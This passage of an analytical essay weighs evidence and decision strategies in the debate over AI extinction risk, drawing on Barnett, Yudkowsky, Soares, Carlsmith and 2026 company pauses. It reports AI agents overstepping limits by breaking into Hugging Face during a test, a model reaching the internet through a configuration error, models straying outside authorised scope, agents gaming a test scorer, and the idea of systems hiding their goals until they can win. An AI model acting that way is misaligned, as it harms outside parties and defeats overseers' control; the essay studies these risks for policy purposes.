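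The example supports only a claim about what is possible. Barnett accepts that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He objects to the much stronger claim that catastrophe is very likely this century unless the world stops AI development. That claim needs a theory of how AI systems get their goals, and the theory should have implications for existing systems.

Early signs may also fail to distinguish between theories. One commenter expects AI to become deadly eventually, but expects a fairly safe system that can do many office jobs to come first. If that system arrives and behaves well, the result will fit both this forecast and the forecast that AI will stay safe, so it would be a mistake for either side to claim it as a victory.

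We should therefore test the parts of the extinction claim separately. The premise that a superintelligence would defeat humanity implies little about today's systems, because they aren't capable of doing so. But developers already train AI systems and can examine the results, so the premise that training produces goals nobody intended implies quite a lot that they can check now.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

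In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues made this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that a theory of training is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, though they don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They add that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

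Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour that developers have trained AIs to show. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could explain away anyone's behaviour in the same way. Someone who brings homemade cookies to the office could have many motives, including a plot to poison everyone, but we don't take that one seriously without specific evidence.

Each side is partly right. Suppose that a well-meaning chatbot would seem friendly in 99% of conversations, and one with other goals but the same training would seem friendly in 95%. A friendly conversation then favours good intentions by only 0.99 to 0.95, which barely changes the odds. We trust a friendly colleague because of what we know about colleagues in general, and we don't have similar knowledge of AI systems. But friendliness doesn't support the view that AI systems have dangerous goals either, so that view rests almost entirely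 on the theory, including a disputed comparison with evolution.

A commenter signing as S.K. replied to the essay point by point. The reply repeats the earlier point that an AI with no real chance of taking over would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also disputes the claim that the misbehaviour of current systems is merely human. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a fixation on spirals in some conversations, and nobody has explained it well. S.K. thinks that even if AI systems did have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from accepting Nazi ideology.

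The first reply is reasonable, but it means neither side can use the absence of takeover attempts as evidence. The spirals are better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, because their theory leads us to expect strange drives that nobody intended. But the spirals are still far from a goal that would lead a system to harm people.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can learn from intermediate systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers must get alignment right before an AI is strong enough to resist them, because there is no second try afterwards. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period. They compare AI systems in that period to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. They think developers could observe and fix problems during this time, as they have made each generation of language models easier to control. S.K. answers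 with the scenario in *AI 2027*, where an intermediate system is already misaligned and nobody notices because researchers can't read its reasoning.

How much we can learn from present evidence depends on which side of this dispute is right. If abilities grow gradually and developers can see what systems are doing, the behaviour of one generation is strong evidence about the next, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence if systems learn to hide their goals before they are dangerous.

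Calling only one side unfalsifiable is also misleading, because the claim that advanced AI won't kill everyone is just as untested. Evidence favours one theory over a rival only when the two predict different observations. However, if a prediction has no date, only its denial can be conclusively refuted.

Probabilities solve part of this problem. If a theory gives a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and its rival gives none, each year without one multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.98, so they halve after about 34 years. Updating on uneventful years doesn't help with claims about what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence.

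### How far an observation should move a probability

To update a probability, we compare how likely the observation was on each theory:

new odds = old odds × (probability on the first theory ÷ probability on the second).

If an observation has a probability of 0.6 on one theory and 0.3 on its rival, it doubles the odds in favour of the first theory. Someone who gave that theory a 50% chance should move to 67%, someone who started at 10% should move to 18%, and someone who started at 90% should move to 95%. All three would be responding correctly, although they would still disagree. An observation that is equally likely on both theories should not change anyone's probability, however alarming or reassuring it is.

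The absence of an expected observation is also evidence. If the event in this example doesn't happen, the odds change from 1:1 to 4:7, and the probability falls to 36%. Anyone who would treat an incident as support for a theory must therefore treat a year without incidents as evidence against it. Likewise, critics who doubt Yudkowsky and Soares because people rarely catch AI systems plotting would have to doubt them less if people caught some.

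It's easy to count the same evidence twice. Five independent observations of this strength would move even odds to 32 to 1, but five reports about one incident count as only one observation. The number of reported incidents can also rise because companies run more AI agents or disclose more of what happens, even if the rate of incidents per use stays the same.

### What each side expected

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about how quickly AI would transform the world. Their exchange gives a fairer test than predictions that people reconstruct afterwards. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky expected growth to continue at about 5% a year until the world ended abruptly.

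One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that regulation and habit would keep early AI from having much effect on the economy. Another was that small differences in ability could have very large effects, since chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of our impact. He also thought that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would behave well and wait to act until it could hide everything.

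World output hasn't grown at anything close to 19% a year, but this hardly favours either forecast, because Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected ordinary growth until AI became much more powerful. Yudkowsky's forecast will clearly have failed if output doubles within four years and life goes on, while a sudden catastrophe after ordinary growth would refute Christiano's.

Yudkowsky's and Christiano's expectations about people are easier to test. Yudkowsky predicted that when an early system learned to avoid things its operators would punish, the operators would mostly be pleased. He thought it less likely that they would recognise the danger and back off, which he said would show "unrealistic amounts of dignity". If they did back off, he expected that they would fail to fix the problem and that somebody else would carry on. Christiano expected that before extremely powerful AI arrived, the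 world would already look strange and people would probably be alarmed.

Carlsmith also expected warning shots. He thought AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people might respond by containing these failures, recalling products and passing new laws. He warned that these responses could still fail if AI abilities rose too quickly or if careful developers lost ground to careless ones.

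### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. In September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In an August study, Anthropic's automated researchers mitigated alignment failures.

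We can compare how likely these events are under two theories. The first is that methods like today's usually leave AI systems with goals that would lead a much more capable version to take control. The second is that developers usually find and correct such goals in time. The table uses invented figures to show how two forecasters might reasonably judge the evidence. Each cell gives the probability of the event under the first theory, then under the second.

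| Observation | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack an outside company during a test | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| A developer shelves a model over safety | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.55, 0.6 |
| Probability of the first theory, starting from 50% | 35% | 70% |

The attack favours the first theory for both, because agents went far beyond what anyone had authorised, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith thought people would probably see failures like this even if they could correct them, and Barnett and colleagues regard cheating on tests as one of the more plausible risks. An interest in the scorer also fits a system that has learned to chase good scores better than it fits one with a long-term plan to take power, though a score-chasing system could still do a great deal of harm.

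Forecaster A gives more weight to the shelving because Yudkowsky had expected developers to be pleased with systems like this, but one of them backed off. Forecaster B replies that one company's decision is weak evidence about its competitors and doesn't show that anyone knows how to fix the model.

They disagree about Anthropic's study for a similar reason. If the automated researchers can fix failures that people hadn't already identified, and the fixes survive further training, the result is good evidence for the second theory. If they reduced only failures that are easy to measure, both theories predict that result about equally well.

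These events also bear on the dispute about intermediate systems. The agents could do real damage to an outside company, but people could still stop and study them, as Barnett and colleagues said would be the case in the middle period. The events don't show how long that period will last, or whether a more capable system would let itself be caught.

We can update Carlsmith's estimate one premise at a time. Someone who thinks the systems he described are now feasible would set his first premise to 100%, which raises his overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. If companies also clearly have strong incentives to build them, the estimate rises to 9.9%. The fourth premise requires over $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and an attack on one company would cause far less. Such an attack might still justify raising the probability of the third premise, while a strong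 response by developers would justify lowering the fourth or fifth.

Forecasters A and B would learn more from an observation if they agreed beforehand on how probable it is under each theory. For example, they could ask whether a method that removes an unintended goal from one model also works, unchanged, on the next, more capable model. If both give success a probability of 0.2 under the first theory and 0.7 under the second, success would lower A's probability for the first theory from 35% to 13% and B's from 70% to 40%. Failure would raise them to 59% and 86%.

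## Choose a plan when the end is better known than the route

Forecasters A and B ended up assigning probabilities of 35% and 70% to the theory that today's methods usually produce AI systems that would take control. Whether they should support different plans depends on how much would be lost under each plan if the theory is true and if it's false, and on whether people can change the outcome along the way.

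### What each verdict implies

If we conclude that a certain kind of AI system would bring about the same bad end by any route, our only useful options are not building it, making it much weaker or giving it a different target. Work on the details of one route is mostly wasted. If we repaired one security hole that the system might use, it would reach the same end another way.

If early history decides the result, modest interventions can have a large effect if they come early. Adding one red ball to Pólya's urn at the start, when it holds one ball of each colour, raises red's expected final share from 50% to 67%. Adding it when the urn holds 50 of each raises the expected share only to 50.5%. But early intervention helps only if we favour the right outcome, and people who try to influence the early history of AI may be wrong about which choices will turn out well.

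When we aren't sure whether the outcome depends on the route, we need a plan that works tolerably in both cases. Some measures help in both. For example, a government that could shut down large data centres quickly could use that power to enforce a permanent ban or to contain a single accident. Other measures help in one case and do harm in the other. It might be good for a careful company to build superintelligence first if the route matters, but if every route leads to the same bad end, that company would only make the end come sooner.

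### A table of losses

In the table below, the bad end is robust if proceeding as now would lead to catastrophe by almost any route. The staged plan is to develop AI in steps, check the results of each step, and prepare in advance to stop. The losses are invented and cover everything the planner cares about, including medical discoveries that a halt would delay.

| Plan | Loss if the bad end is robust | Loss if it isn't |
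|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 10 |
| Halt | 30 | 30 |
| Proceed in stages, with a halt prepared | 45 | 15 |

If p is the probability that the bad end is robust, the expected loss is 10 + 90p from proceeding, 30 from halting, and 15 + 30p from the staged plan. Proceeding and halting break even at p = 20/90, or about 22%. At that point both have an expected loss of 30, while the staged plan's is about 22, so someone who debates only whether to proceed or halt overlooks the best choice. Proceeding has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 8%, the staged plan between 8% and 50%, and halting above 50%. If we treat the two forecasters' theory as the robust case, A should choose the staged plan and B should choose to halt.

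People who can't agree on a probability can use minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A plan's regret in a given case is how much worse it does than the best plan for that case. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if the bad end is robust | Regret if it isn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 70 | 0 | 70 |
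| Halt | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Proceed in stages | 15 | 5 | 15 |

The rule selects the staged plan here, but it would do so even if we had excellent evidence that p was only 1%, when proceeding would have a lower expected loss. Its choice also depends, oddly, on which other plans are listed. Suppose we add an extreme plan with a loss of 0 if the bad end is robust and 100 if it isn't. Its largest regret is 90, so the rule rejects it. But the best possible loss in the robust case is now 0, which raises the largest regret of the staged plan to 45 and that of halting to 30, so the rule now selects halting.

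The result also depends heavily on the size of the worst loss. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, proceeding and halting break even at 2%. People who care a lot about future generations tend to assign catastrophe a large loss. Others think a loss of 30 is far too low for a halt that might last decades.

### When the warning comes too late

The staged plan's loss is 45 only if a warning arrives before the point of no return and people act on it. If the warning arrives later, the loss is 100, the same as for proceeding. If q is the chance of a timely warning in the robust case, the staged plan's expected loss in that case is 45q + 100(1 − q), or 100 − 55q.

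| Chance of a timely warning | Range of p in which the staged plan is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8% to 50% |
| 75% | 11% to 34% |
| 50% | 15% to 26% |
| Below 32% | None |

If there is a 30% chance that the bad end is robust, the staged plan beats halting only if a timely warning is at least 64% likely. Treating a late warning as a separate case also makes halting the best choice under minimax regret, because the staged plan has a regret of 70 in that case, while halting's largest regret is 20.

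Supporters of a staged plan therefore need to show that its checks would catch the problem in time. However many stages there are, q is low if the system hides its goals until it can win. Even when people saw a warning, they would sometimes argue for months about what it meant.

### Robust decision making

Most real decisions have more than two possible futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research institute RAND described a method for such decisions in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The method is meant for deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value them.

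In robust decision making, the people affected by a decision list their goals, the plans they could adopt and the facts they are unsure about. Analysts build a computer model that connects these, then run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain facts, without assigning probabilities. They look for what the failures have in common, which usually suggests a change to the plan. They then run the revised plan through the same combinations and see what the improvement costs. People have to judge likelihood only at the end, when they decide whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth paying to avoid.

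RAND researchers used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. Climate models gave conflicting projections of whether the region would become wetter or drier. The team tested the agency's long-term plan in hundreds of futures and found that it was most vulnerable when the climate became drier while the agency could import less water and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could reduce the danger without first settling which climate model was right, by saving more water early and revising the plan if supplies ran short.

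The method depends on a roughly correct model of what each plan does. Engineers understand reservoirs well enough to build one, but nobody has a comparable model of how training produces an AI system's goals, and running a bad model ten thousand times doesn't correct its errors. The method might still show which disagreements affect the choice of plan. In the small table above, two people who put p at 15% and 40% would choose the same plan if they both expect timely warnings.

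### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands developed a related approach, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in a 2013 paper. Planners first identify the conditions in which each possible measure would stop being good enough. They estimate how soon those conditions could arrive if change is slow or fast, and work out which measures could replace the ones that fail. They then choose what to do now, protect the options they may need later, and decide which observations will trigger the next step.

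England's Environment Agency took a similar approach to flooding in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012. It planned to maintain and improve the existing defences, set land aside for larger ones, monitor signs such as sea level, and review the plan regularly. It could do this without knowing how high the sea would be in 2100. When the agency updated the plan in 2023, it moved the date for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It expects to choose by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the barrier, although the new arrangement doesn't have to be ready until 2070.

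Those dates are far apart because large defences take decades to plan and build. Suppose a barrier stops being adequate when the sea has risen by 60 cm, and a new one takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, people have to start when it has risen by 30 cm, but if it rises by 2 cm a year, they have to start immediately.

The same calculation is less reassuring for AI. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a new law takes a year to pass, the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the law takes two years, the trigger has to be set at one sixty-fourth. Overestimating the dangerous level by a factor of eight would use up the whole one-year margin.

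In November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies made proposals that resemble adaptive pathways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that one of them would let a qualified agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

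Both plans lack the numbers needed to decide when to act. Amodei gives no specific thresholds, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of a language model's loss in bits. A model with a loss of 2 bits has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is useful because developers can forecast the loss well, but abilities don't follow reliably from the loss, so two models with the same perplexity could differ in how dangerous they are. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.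 OpenAI would combine it with other tests, and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

### What scenarios are good for

Planners also prepare for uncertain futures by writing stories about them. In the early 1970s, the oil company Shell wrote scenarios in which oil-producing countries sharply raised the price of oil. When that happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about how to respond. A scenario can be useful even if its details are wrong, because it makes people check whether their plan depends on something that might change.

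Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. But the longer story can't be more likely, because it includes the suspension and adds an invasion. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

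A vivid story about AI can mislead a planner into focusing on one route. After reading *AI 2027*, someone might prepare for China stealing an American company's model exactly as the scenario describes. Blocking that route changes little if most other routes lead to the same bad outcome. Even if they don't, the story's route is only one of many possible ones.

Writing several scenarios with different ends helps, but the writers may still share the same assumptions. Robust decision making is a better safeguard where there is a usable model, because analysts build their scenarios from cases where the plan fails. Without a model, planners can assume that their plan has failed and write down the simplest ways this could have happened. They can then remove every detail that wouldn't change what they do.

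### Unsure of the outcome but not of the strategy

In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that people can know what to do without knowing how things will end. A game of chess can end in a vast number of positions, but players still know strategies that usually work, such as getting the king to safety early. The same is true in politics, business and engineering.

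In the table of losses, if timely warnings are certain, the staged plan has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a robust bad end is between 10% and 45%. So someone who is very unsure of the outcome, and puts the chance anywhere in that range, can still know which plan to choose.

Vinding wants to reduce the suffering of all sentient beings, including those in the distant future, and accepts that this aim involves more uncertainty than winning a game. He still considers some strategies reasonably robust: building up a movement and its abilities, encouraging people to care about suffering, and promoting cooperation.

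Other philosophers doubt that we can weigh long-run effects at all. In her 2016 paper "Cluelessness", Hilary Greaves separates two kinds of ignorance. If we have no reason to think that an action's unknown effects will be good rather than bad, we can let the possibilities cancel out. But sometimes we have serious reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. For example, concern about AI risk helped to motivate the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now among the companies advancing AI fastest. People who know the history well still disagree about whether founding them has made the world safer.

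Suppose an action brings a clear benefit of 10 now and has a long-run effect of either +1,000 or −1,000. If we know only that the chance of the good effect is between 45% and 55%, the expected value is between −90 and +110. We can't tell whether acting is better than doing nothing, because the benefit of 10 is too small to rule out an expected loss.

This is a strong reply to Vinding's comparison with chess, because chess players learned their strategies from many games with clear results, and nobody has a record of effects over thousands of years. It's weaker against plans with nearer aims, because we can find out within years whether a monitoring system catches AI agents that break rules, or whether a government can shut down a data centre in an hour. The doubt applies equally to doing nothing, so it doesn't support carrying on as now.

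### What current proposals assume about the end

Disagreements about AI policy are partly disagreements about whether people can still change the end.

| Proposal | Assumption about the end | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| International halt | Nearly every route leads to extinction | Someone keeps building in secret |
| Pacing | Careful choices can make the risk very small | The extra time doesn't produce a solution |
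| Resilience | Society can recover from AI failures | The first serious failure is permanent |
| Iterative development | Each system gives warning about the next | Systems behave well until it's too late |

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence. In their book, they suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre. This follows from their premises, because if they are right about the end, better safety work at a particular company would change only the route.

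However, the table's loss of 30 for a halt assumes that the halt holds. Suppose it has an even chance of holding in the robust case, and the loss is 100 if it fails. Its expected loss in that case rises to 65, and its break-even point with proceeding rises from 22% to 36%. That would matter to someone with a middling estimate of the risk, but not to someone who puts it above 90%, because an unreliable halt is still much better than none. The staged plan also needs a halt that holds if its checks find a problem.

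Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States, and that Casar thinks slowing down is not enough.

Amodei believes that the outcome of building AI depends on the route taken. In his November essay, he argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but he thinks today's models are strong enough for that.

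How much a delay helps depends on how fast researchers are progressing. If they have a 10% chance each year of finding a reliable way to control superintelligence, two extra years give them a 19% chance. If the chance is 0.1% a year, two years add almost nothing. Amodei also opposes a full halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict the chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

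Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will be enough, and doesn't explain how he would find out if he were wrong. This gap is serious because a promise to stop is useful only if something would trigger it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he thinks commercial incentives shape how a technology develops and regulation shapes those incentives, so he objects to letting the industry police itself. If early choices matter as much as Amodei thinks, it also matters a great deal who makes them, and Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

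In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly, as electricity did, because people and institutions take decades to adapt to a new technology. They recommend resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm and recover from it, for example by reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. They oppose trying to keep advanced AI in very few hands because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

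Many of these measures would be worth having under any of the four assumptions, but resilience can't replace a halt in the robust case, because humanity can't recover from extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares would say the same about iterative development, in which a company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and improves the next one. This method has worked well for ordinary software, but the models that broke out at OpenAI in 2026 were still in testing or training, so waiting until release to look for problems is too late. Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally.

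Altman and Brockman add their own assumption that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it became intelligent enough. If so, giving a system the right target wouldn't be enough, and people would also have to limit its strength.

### Where the pauses and agreements stand

OpenAI slowed model development in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a model called Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. It paused again in September after a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet.

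The September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service they tested that was still connected. OpenAI now intends to train its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

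Cutting off the internet closes many routes at once, so it's a better response than repairing single holes. But OpenAI resumed training because it had improved containment and monitoring, which doesn't show that its models had stopped trying to get out. Its decision to keep them offline suggests that it isn't assuming they had. The pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work within days of an incident, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could stop for a year while its competitors carried on. OpenAI describes the September pause as having a "real competitive cost", and says it doesn't know whether other companies follow similar standards.

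Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he describes it and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow longer. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a serious flaw takes 30 days on average to find, and is equally likely to be found on each day it remains hidden, researchers would find it within 14 days 37% of the time, within 60 days 86% of the time and within 90 days 95% of the time. If the wait were the last chance to catch the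 flaw, these percentages would be values of q. The staged plan would then be best only if p were between about 20% and 23% for a 14-day wait, or between about 10% and 40% for a 60-day wait.

Outsiders can now check some of this work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to Anthropic employees' since mid-October. OpenAI made the same commitment. But thezvi writes that evaluators aren't getting everything the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect intellectual property.

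In September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports internal controls and outside auditing. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could bring a warning sooner, but it doesn't commit either country to stop.

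Neither government has accepted a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, and that China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. According to Punto Informatico, a federal law has a better chance in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could still veto it.
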